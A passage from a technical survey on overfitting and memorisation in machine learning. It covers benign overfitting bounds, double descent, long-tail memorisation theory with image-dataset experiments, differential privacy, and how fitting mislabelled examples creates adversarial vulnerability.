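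$$c\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2\lambda_1\max\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\ \tfrac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big\} + c\,\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a constant and δ is not exponentially small in n.

The first term bounds how much the fit distorts the signal, and it is small when the total variance of the inputs is small compared with nλ₁. In units of σ², the ratio k\*/n is the usual error from estimating k\* weights from n examples, and n/R is the error from the stored noise. In the example these are 1/1,000 and 1,000/100,000, which match the 0.001σ² and 0.01σ² above.

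The noise part of the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. They also prove that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ² when k\* is too large a fraction of n. The signal part is looser, allowing an error of about 0.1θ₁² in the example when the actual error is 0.0001θ₁². A sharper bound in the survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin gives the right order.

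Two fixed sequences of variances, each covering infinitely many directions, show how much the rate of decay matters. The entries are approximations for large k and n.

| Quantity | λₖ = 1/(k ln²(k+1)) | λₖ = 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance after direction k | 1/ln k | 1/k |
| r_k | k ln k | k |
| k\* | bn/ln n | bn |
| k\*/n | b/ln n, which tends to 0 | b, which does not shrink |
| n/R at k\* | 1/(b ln n), which tends to 0 | 1/(3b), which does not shrink |
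| Overfitting | Benign | Not benign |

With λₖ = 1/k², there are never enough comparably weak directions to spread the noise across. The noise ends up in directions along which new inputs vary noticeably, and more data doesn't help. With the slower decay, the excess risk tends to zero, but extremely slowly. Increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million only halves the noise terms.

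Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the variance in the kth direction is 1/(k^α ln^γ(k+1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and γ > 1. Overfitting can be benign for a much wider range of variances when the number of dimensions p is finite but grows faster than the sample size n. The main variances may then fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has a small extra variance ε and that εp/n tends to zero more slowly than exponentially in n. Benign overfitting in linear regression therefore requires overparameterisation, and most of the extra directions must hardly matter for prediction.

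### Double descent

The same model shows what happens to test error as the number of parameters grows. Suppose all p directions have equal variance and the inputs are Gaussian. A standard calculation gives a noise contribution of σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For n = 1,000:

| Parameters p | Noise contribution to excess risk |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0σ² |
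| 990 | 110σ² |
| 1,010 | 111σ² |
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.01σ² |

At p = n, there is typically just one θ that fits the data, and it may need very large weights to fit the noise. With more parameters, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the effect of the noise across many small weights. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named the resulting curve "double descent", in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the point of interpolation and falls again. It reports this pattern for a wide range of models and datasets.

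Benign overfitting requires both a low noise contribution and a signal that lies mostly in a few high-variance directions, as in the first example. When all directions have equal variance, the minimum-norm interpolator loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, which is 99% at p = 100,000.

Double descent conflicts less with classical statistics than it may seem to. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that the peak in error appears only at new inputs, whereas much of the classical theory concerned fresh labels at the training inputs, where all interpolating models have the same error. When error is plotted against the effective number of parameters used on new inputs, instead of the raw number, the curve has the textbook U shape.

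### A spike at each data point

Benign overfitting doesn't require a linear model, or even a high dimension. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, proved this with a weighted average of nearby labels:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)}{\sum_i K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)}, \qquad K(u) = \lVert u\rVert^{-a}\ \text{ for } \lVert u\rVert \le 1,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

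The bandwidth h sets the size of the neighbourhood. As x approaches a training input xᵢ, the weight on yᵢ grows without limit, so the function passes through every label, however noisy. Slightly further away, the weight is spread over many labels and their noise averages out. The function is therefore fairly smooth, with a narrow spike at each data point.

The error depends on how smooth the target is. For β ≤ 1, a target is β-smooth if |f\*(x) − f\*(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L. For larger β, the definition puts a similar condition on derivatives. The averaged labels come from within distance h, so the squared bias is of order h^(2β). A neighbourhood contains on the order of nh^d training points, so the variance is of order σ²/(nh^d). The two balance when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives

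$$\text{excess risk} \le C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

No method, interpolating or not, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for every β-smooth target. The proof assumes that the input density is bounded above and away from zero, and that a < d/2, which keeps the spikes narrow enough for the variance bound to hold.

Belkin and colleagues covered smoothness up to β = 2. Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, extended the result to every β > 0 by fitting local polynomials instead of local averages. With high probability, their function is continuous and interpolates the data. They also built a version that adapts to the target's unknown smoothness, up to any chosen maximum.

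In these estimators, the singularity of K at zero makes the function fit the data exactly, while h alone controls the trade-off between bias and variance. Zero training error therefore does not show whether h is too large or too small. Replacing K with an ordinary bounded kernel would remove the spikes and leave the rate unchanged, so the spikes do not help either. They are harmless only on average over ordinary new inputs. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* proves that they do harm when an adversary can move the input.

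Even the best possible rate can be very slow. With β = 2 and d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR10 images, the exponent is 4/3,076, and halving the bound would take 2⁷⁶⁹ times as much data. Image classifiers must use far more structure than smoothness, and these theorems do not identify that structure.

### When the dimension stays fixed

Spikes have to be narrow, and training methods that prefer smooth functions don't produce narrow spikes when the dimension is low. Consider noisy points on a line, joined by straight segments. Between two neighbouring points, the noise in the prediction is (1 − t)ξᵢ + tξᵢ₊₁, where t runs from 0 to 1. Its average square is

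$$\sigma^2\int_0^1\big((1-t)^2+t^2\big)\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$$

More data brings the points closer together, but each error still spreads all the way to the next point. The noise contribution therefore stays at two thirds of σ², however large n becomes.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved a general version. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order s, using averages of their q-th powers. The theorem covers every interpolating function whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, for d/q < s < 1.5d/q. With high probability, once n is large enough,

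$$\text{excess risk} \ge C\,\gamma^{-qd/(sq-d)}$$

where C > 0 does not depend on n. The inputs must have a density bounded above and away from zero on a bounded region, the labels must be noisy everywhere but without heavy tails, and the best possible predictor must itself have a finite Sobolev norm.

The proof has three steps:

- Placing a separate bump at each training point gives one function that interpolates the data, which limits how large the smallest norm can be.
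- A constant fraction of the training points have labels that are clearly off and lie at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbours.
- A function with a limited norm can't return to the right value immediately. Around at least half of these points, it stays wrong throughout a ball with a radius proportional to n^(−1/d).

Each ball has a volume proportional to 1/n and the number of balls is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows. This argument does not apply to the spiky estimators, because γ is not bounded for them and their norms are much larger than the minimum.

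*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) had already proved, in a similar setting with Gaussian noise, that the harm occurs even without exact interpolation, as long as the training error is a fixed fraction below σ². The result extends to infinitely wide networks in the regime where training acts as a kernel method. With the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, these networks do not overfit benignly at any fixed dimension d ≥ 2.

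Haas and colleagues also repaired the problem by adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to ReLU. They tested this with networks of 20,000 hidden units trained on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary network fitted the noise and predicted badly, while the modified one fitted it with sharp spikes and had nearly optimal test error. The experiment was very small, and they do not know how to design such activation functions for more complex networks. For a kernel with built-in spikes, they proved that interpolation achieves the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n. Since well-chosen regularisation achieves that rate too, they conclude that overfitting is "neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful" when the kernel is suitable.

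### How far this reaches into deep learning

It is unclear whether fixed dimension describes image data well. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves 99% of its length in one dimension, but only a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume in 3,072 dimensions. The lower bounds could therefore be true but negligible for images, and the proof by Haas and colleagues doesn't show how their constant depends on the dimension d. However, real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension may be much lower.

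Results showing that overfitting is benign in high dimension also have demanding conditions. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a theorem in which two-layer networks trained on a constant target with flipped labels overfit benignly if the input dimension d is at least of order n² log n. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures, n² log n is about 27 billion, while d is 3,072. Some kernel methods need a much smaller d. If n lies between d and d², Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give a variance of order σ²(d/n + n/d²), which for CIFAR10 would be about 0.07σ² up to a constant. But their theorem assumes independent input coordinates, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

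The linear theorem doesn't directly apply to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models in their weights, and the relevant variances may decay slowly enough for the theorem. However, Bartlett and colleagues note that the proof also requires the features to be a linear transformation of independent coordinates, which they are not in these networks. Networks that learn new features during training fit the theorem's assumptions even less well.

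Classification tolerates small errors better than regression, because a prediction can be slightly off without changing the class. If a share η of the training labels is flipped between two classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier repeats the flipped labels on nearby inputs, so its test error tends to about η as the training set grows. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, where the damage persists but does not become total. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels look closer to this than to the benign case, since their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. But the number of training images was fixed, so those experiments can't show whether the damage would disappear with more data.

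## When memorising rare examples improves accuracy

Benign overfitting explains how a model can fit wrong labels without much harm. It doesn't explain why fitting every example is worthwhile, because in the theorems on benign overfitting, a method that averages out the noise predicts at least as well. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposed that some of the labels a network can fit only by memorising are correct, and that fitting them helps it predict other rare cases.

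### The long-tail argument

Photographs of birds show many species, from many angles and against many backgrounds. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of such subpopulations. A few are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data, known as the long tail. The argument has four premises:

- Many subpopulations are so rare that a training set of n examples contains only one member of each. Such an example is called a singleton.
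- The rest of the training set does not reveal a singleton's label.
- Fitting a singleton improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
- A single example doesn't show whether its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data or far less.

If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, fitting its one example can raise accuracy by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A learner that can't tell these cases apart has to memorise both kinds of example to benefit from the useful ones.

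The third premise does not hold for every method. The spiky estimators in the theory of benign overfitting fit each label while barely changing predictions nearby. Feldman notes that one could alter any learner to get all its training examples wrong without changing its test error, since new inputs almost never coincide with training inputs. Fitting an example affects test accuracy only if the prediction on it is tied to predictions on similar inputs, a property Feldman calls coupling. Feldman shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimension when the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. It is a plausible assumption for deep networks.

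### The cost of not fitting

In Feldman's simplest model, each of N points stands for one subpopulation. The model draws each point's frequency independently from a known list and rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. It draws the labels separately from the frequencies, and all training labels are correct. Then for any learning algorithm,

$$\text{expected test error} \;\ge\; \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons not fitted}\big]$$

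$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. A point with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so by Bayes' rule τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly once. The "best achievable error" is the lowest error any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data.

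In the proof, test error is a sum over points, each contributing its frequency times the probability of a wrong prediction. Labels carry no information about frequencies, so the expected frequency of a training point depends only on how often it appeared. For a singleton, this expected frequency is τ₁, so getting one wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error without improving predictions on unseen points. The full theorem has similar terms for points that appeared twice, three times and so on.

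The table applies the formula to n = 50,000 examples with two equally likely classes. The last column gives the extra test error of a learner that guesses the labels of all singletons at random. Feldman computed the first row, for 50,000 subpopulations. The other two rows are approximate calculations from the same formula.

| Frequencies of the subpopulations | Singletons in the training set | τ₁ | Extra test error |
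|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail: the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law) | 8,500 | 0.47/n | 4% |
| Light tail: each is 1% rarer than the one before | 100 | 1/n | 0.1% |
| 100 common ones make up 90% of the data, a billion outliers the rest | 5,000 | 0.000005/n | 0.00003% |

Under Zipf's law the best achievable error is 8.5%, all of it from subpopulations missing from the training set, and failing to fit the singletons raises the error by almost half. With the light tail, each singleton matters more, but there are very few of them. In the last row there are thousands of singletons, but they come from subpopulations so rare that fitting them barely reduces the error. Memorisation therefore improves accuracy when subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial share of the data.

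It is hard to say which row describes real images. Feldman cites counts of object classes and viewpoints in one image dataset, and these counts have long tails. But the subpopulations that matter depend on the network's internal representation and may not match human categories, so we can't count them directly.

### Wrong labels among rare examples

The basic theorem assumes that every training label is correct. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, point out that standard benchmarks are designed to come close to this. The makers of ImageNet, for example, often left out pictures on which annotators disagreed. On this view, interpolation may look harmless partly because the labels contain little noise to fit.

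Feldman's theory allows for some label noise. In an extended theorem, not fitting a singleton adds τ₁ times a margin to the expected error. The margin is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. With two classes and a noise rate η among the singletons, the margin is 1 − 2η if the rest of the data gives no information about the label, so fitting singletons is still best as long as η is below one half.

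But the noise rate among rare examples may be much higher than average. If 5% of all labels are wrong and every wrong label belongs to a singleton, the noise rate among singletons is 29%, because singletons make up 17% of the training set under Zipf's law. The margin is then 0.41, and the accuracy lost by guessing singletons' labels falls from 4% to about 1.6%.

When a subpopulation has many training examples, a wrong label can be identified from the other labels, and memorising it can reduce accuracy. The theory therefore gives a reason to fit wrong labels on rare examples, but not to interpolate noisy data in general.

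### Useful and useless examples that look alike

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case of the fourth premise. Half the data comes from about n subpopulations with frequency 1/(2n) each, and the other half from about 2ⁿ subpopulations that are exponentially rare. A training set of n examples then contains about 0.3n singletons from the first group and 0.5n from the second. A learner could ignore singletons from the second group with almost no loss of accuracy, but it cannot tell them apart from those in the first.

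*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) objects that such theories group valid but atypical examples with noise. It cites earlier work on telling the two apart, in which models lose less accuracy under adversarial changes on valid rare examples than on noisy ones, and the predictions of separately trained models differ less.

This is a fair criticism of applying the theory directly to images. The data points in Feldman's model have no content beyond their identity, whereas a picture of a dog labelled "aeroplane" contains evidence that the label is wrong. Such evidence is less useful for correctly labelled outliers, because a single picture may not show how common its kind is. Better detection of noise would therefore reduce useless memorisation but not eliminate it.

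### Memorised examples in image datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To estimate label memorisation, they trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets, each on a random 70% of the training set. The estimate for an example is the share of networks trained with it that classify it correctly, minus the same share for networks trained without it. By their error bound, the typical error is at most about 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.035 for the others.

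About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the memorised group also included mislabelled pictures and outliers, which should be useless according to the theory.

The theory also predicts that individual memorised examples help with particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to estimate how much each training example raised accuracy on each test example. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 0.15.

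| Dataset | Pairs found | Test examples involved | Share of the test set | Test examples with only one such training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has many examples of each digit and little variety, so the theory predicts few pairs. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang retrained networks without the training examples in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test examples in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the memorised examples helped almost only with the test pictures that resembled them.

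Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. These made up less than a fifth of the pairs, and most of the others were similar pictures taken separately. A benchmark without duplicates would still show a benefit from memorisation, but a smaller one.

### The reliability of the estimates

Estimates of influence are noisy, so selecting the highest ones favours those that are too high by chance. Feldman and Zhang checked this on CIFAR-100 by repeating the selection with two separate sets of 2,000 networks. The two selections contained 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each also appeared in the other. Other architectures with similar accuracy gave similar results.

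As a larger check, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test picture, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts how strongly a network favours the correct class, based only on which pictures it trained on. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs. The formulas also helped to predict the effect of removing chosen examples. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the total, made the network wrong. This dependence on small groups is looser than the one-to-one pairs, but it confirms that retraining on random subsets can reveal real effects.

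Methods that need less computation have done worse. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, they found 38 examples in CIFAR-100 with a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already trained on every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer made little difference. Influence functions use derivatives at the trained weights to approximate the effect of removing an example. Usynin and colleagues recommend retraining instead where there is enough computing power, because influence functions correlate poorly with the results of removing examples and retraining deep networks.

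### Turning memorisation down or up

Removing an example takes away everything a network could learn from it, so the removal experiments can't isolate the effect of memorisation. A more direct test is to keep the examples but discourage the network from memorising them. Becker and colleagues did this with their random-label penalty on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training pictures. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose.

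This fits the theory, but the penalty targets features that identify individual pictures rather than label memorisation itself. The experiment also concerns rare classes, whereas Feldman's argument is mainly about rare subpopulations within classes.

Arpit and colleagues had earlier concluded from experiments with dropout that memorisation isn't necessary for learning. Feldman replies that almost all their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, while reaching at most 78% test accuracy. The regularisation made it harder to memorise random labels but did not stop the networks from memorising many real ones.

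Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, added memorisation to a small network. They recorded the trained network's remaining errors on the training set, then corrected each new prediction using the errors on the most similar training examples. This improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and also helped with predicting text. Stored examples can therefore help a network too small to fit all the training data, but they may not be necessary, since a larger network might learn the same distinctions.

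### Storing irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but Brown and colleagues prove that accurate learning can also require storing nearly everything about the inputs. In one of their problems, each input is a string of d bits. The members of each subpopulation share particular values at a small random set of positions and have random bits everywhere else. The learner must identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to, often after seeing just one earlier member.

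A learner that has seen only one member of a subpopulation cannot identify the fixed bits, so it can only store the string, most of which is irrelevant, and later look for the closest match. Suppose d = 3,072, with 300 fixed bits per subpopulation and one stored string from each of 1,000 subpopulations. A new string agrees with the stored member of its own subpopulation in about 1,686 positions, and with each of the others in about 1,536, give or take 28. The closest match comes from the correct subpopulation about 98% of the time. This falls to roughly 70% if the learner keeps only half of each string, and to roughly 30% if it keeps a quarter.

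Brown and colleagues' theorem covers every way of compressing the data, not only dropping bits. For suitable problems, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best achievable must satisfy

$$I(S;\, \theta \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$$

where S is the training set, θ the trained model and P the full data distribution. Since S contains on the order of nd bits, the model must retain a constant fraction of them. Conditioning on P means that only details specific to the training set count. In experiments with artificial data of this kind, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons.

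The result depends on having few examples per subpopulation, and the proofs assume that subpopulations are independent. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that learners need to memorise less as the number of examples grows. In its main problem, the learner must tell whether an input comes from a particular Gaussian cluster or from a background distribution. Given m examples from the cluster, any learner with non-trivial accuracy must store on the order of d/m bits of excess information about them. Simple algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this when m is at most √d. For the bit-string problem, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4ᵐ.

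### Near-interpolation without rare examples

Long tails are only one reason to fit the training data closely. Cheng and colleagues study linear regression in which the signal is spread evenly over all directions and the number of dimensions d is γ times n, for a fixed γ > 1. They measure memorisation by training error, and ask how large this error can be before predictions get worse.

For inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1, a true weight vector with expected squared length 1, and label noise of variance σ², the threshold is

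$$\epsilon_\sigma^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1 - 1/\gamma} \quad \text{for small } \sigma$$

Any linear estimator with a training error above the threshold predicts worse than the best one, and the gap grows at least in proportion to the training error once that error is well above the threshold. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights, this extends to essentially all estimators. For γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance, so the best estimator must fit most of the noise. When labels are this clean, nearly everything in them is signal, and with fewer examples than dimensions the learner needs all of it.

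The best estimator is still ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large weights and so does not interpolate exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator does slightly worse. The case for close fitting also weakens as noise increases. At σ² = 1, the threshold from the exact version of the formula is about 56% of the noise variance. Like the long-tail theory, this result justifies close fitting mainly when labels are clean.

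### Combining rare features

In Feldman's theory, a memorised example helps only with inputs from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorised features can also help with inputs that combine them in ways that never occurred in training.

The theory concerns linear regression with many features, most of them rare. Suppose a rare feature appears in just one training example, alongside common ones. Other examples determine the weights of the common features. Subtracting the common features' contribution from the label leaves the rare feature's contribution plus the noise in that one label. A model can learn several rare features separately in this way, then add their contributions when they appear together in a new input. If the new input combines t features that each appeared once in training, the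 additional squared error is at most of order σ²t, up to a logarithmic factor. The argument requires feature frequencies to fall fast enough that most training examples contain at most one rare feature.

Zhou and colleagues then trained networks to add the values of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits. They included 10 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and assigned each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in only one training example, while each test example contained two of them. The table gives the test loss with and without strong weight decay, which kept the networks from fitting the training data as closely.

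| How the network combines the pictures | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The first three networks could combine characters they had seen only once, and they combined them much better when they had fitted the training data closely. The fourth also fitted its training data but could not combine the characters, so the benefit depends on the architecture. The test reused the training set's Omniglot pictures, so it measured how well the networks combined characters but not how well they recognised new drawings. Weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memorisation.

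### Accuracy under differential privacy

If memorisation is necessary for high accuracy, training methods that prevent it should produce less accurate models, which can be tested using differential privacy. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can affect each training step and adds random noise.

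The limit on label memorisation depends heavily on ε. Suppose networks trained without a certain example get its label right in 10% of runs. At ε = 1, networks trained with it can get the label right in at most about 27% of runs, so its label memorisation can't exceed about 0.17. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000 and the guarantee alone would allow nearly complete memorisation, so results at ε = 1 are a much stricter test.

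*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) compares its method with DP-SGD results from 2022 on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. DP-SGD reached 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at the weakest privacy level compared, while ordinary training has long exceeded 95%. The 2026 paper's method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1 but protects only the training inputs, not their labels. For ImageNet at ε = 8, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites 39.2% as the state of the art, about half the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' regularised Inception network, which was trained without privacy.

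The theory predicts gaps in this direction, but these are probably too large for the long tail alone to explain. Removing the most memorised third of ImageNet lowered the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's networks by only 3.4 points. The noise in DP-SGD also makes common patterns harder to learn, and better methods might recover some of the accuracy lost this way. However, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that improvements on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to medical images.

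Feldman cites studies in which private training mostly failed on outliers and atypical examples, and in which accuracy fell more for poorly represented groups. This would be expected if memorisation matters most for rare cases, and it means that limiting memorisation can harm some groups more than others.

Pretraining considerably narrows the accuracy gap between private and non-private training. *DP-MicroAdam* compares methods that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy and then fine-tune it privately on CIFAR-10. With a small vision transformer and ε = 8, the best method reached 93.75% accuracy, compared with 97.20% without privacy. A pretrained network may already recognise many pictures that would be rare to a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so it depends less on memorising their labels. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining, and the network may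 have memorised rare ImageNet examples then.

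## How fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples

Memorising a rare example can improve accuracy if its label is correct, but a classifier that fits a wrong label makes an error at that point, and an attacker may be able to move nearby inputs onto it. In the example on the line, 10 wrong labels among 100 training points made about 18% of inputs vulnerable, although the test error was zero. For real images, the share of vulnerable inputs depends on how many inputs lie close to a mislabelled training example and how far the error extends around each one.

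### Mislabelled examples in dense regions

Sanyal and colleagues proved a general result for data concentrated in a limited number of small regions. Suppose K balls of radius ρ/2 together contain a share c of the data. Each ball contains at least a share a/K, and all inputs in the same ball have the same true label. Wrong labels occur independently at rate η. If

$$n \ge \frac{K}{\eta a}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

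then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least c. The proof is short:

- A training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηa/K.
- The probability that none of the n examples does so is at most exp(−nηa/K), which is at most δ/K.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every ball contains a mislabelled example.
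- Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example.

If η = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and each of 100 balls holds 1% of the data, about 18,400 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

Real images probably do not meet these conditions. Paleka and Sanyal found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are not much further apart than images from the same class. Balls large enough to hold much of the data would therefore probably contain images from more than one class.

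### A bound for any distribution

Paleka and Sanyal removed both the density condition and the single-class condition. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover every possible input. For two classes and independent label noise at rate η, if

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof finds a quarter of the data that must be vulnerable:

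- One of the classes makes up at least half of the data. The rest of the proof concerns only that class.
- Some balls may contain less than 1/(2N) of the class. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold less than half of it. The remaining balls hold at least half of the class, which is a quarter of all data.
- With high probability, at least n/4 training examples belong to the class. Each lands in a given remaining ball with a wrong label with probability at least η/(2N). The probability that they all miss is at most exp(−nη/(8N)), or δ/(2N).
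- With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining ball therefore contains a mislabelled example of the class, within distance ρ of every input in the ball.

The balls can now contain both classes, because the proof counts only inputs with the same true label as the mislabelled example. The bound holds whether adversarial risk is measured against the true label of the original input or that of the altered input.

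The theorem also applies to part of a distribution. If N balls cover a region that holds a share c of the data, and n meets the theorem's condition with η replaced by cη, the adversarial risk is guaranteed to be at least c/4. Suppose 20% of the data lies in a region so small that one ball covers it, while the rest is spread across a high-dimensional cube. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,500 examples guarantee a risk of at least 5%, whatever the cube's dimension.

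Without such concentration, the required number of examples quickly becomes enormous. On the line, with ρ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 100 and the theorem needs about 66,000 examples. The direct calculation gives an expected risk of 25% with only about 140, so the constants are loose. In high dimension, the size of the cover is a much bigger problem. For MNIST, where d = 784, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that ρ = 0.2 would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures. (Dividing the cube of possible pixel values into smaller cubes of side 0.2 gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is just as unattainable.)

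### The effect in trained networks

The effect appears in networks trained on about 50,000 images. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to a varying share of the training images, then attacked the networks by altering images in many small steps within the permitted radius. On both datasets, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, this pattern held for ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. With 10% label noise and a radius of 0.004, or about 1/255, DenseNet121 had an adversarial error of around 80%.

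These curves show that wrong labels make networks more vulnerable, but not that they are the only cause of vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but stress that removing them would not make networks robust.

A smaller experiment by Sanyal and colleagues helps separate the effect of having wrong labels in the training set from the effect of fitting them. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers.

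| Variance of the pixel noise | Fit to the wrong labels | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The network cannot fit them | Low | Low |
| 0.3 | It begins to fit them as label noise increases | Very low | Rises rapidly once fitting begins |
| 0.5 | It fits them all | Rises | Rises more |

With little pixel noise, the examples of each digit are almost identical, so the network cannot distinguish the mislabelled ones. More pixel noise gives it details to memorise, but also changes the classification problem, so differences between the rows cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. The middle row is better evidence because the pixel noise is fixed and the adversarial error rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels.

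In the network's internal representations, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, which also suggests that fitting wrong labels creates them. After 20 iterations, the network separated the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. There were far fewer adversarial examples at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted all the labels. Stopping training early may therefore improve robustness by leaving the wrong labels unfitted.

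### Inductive bias

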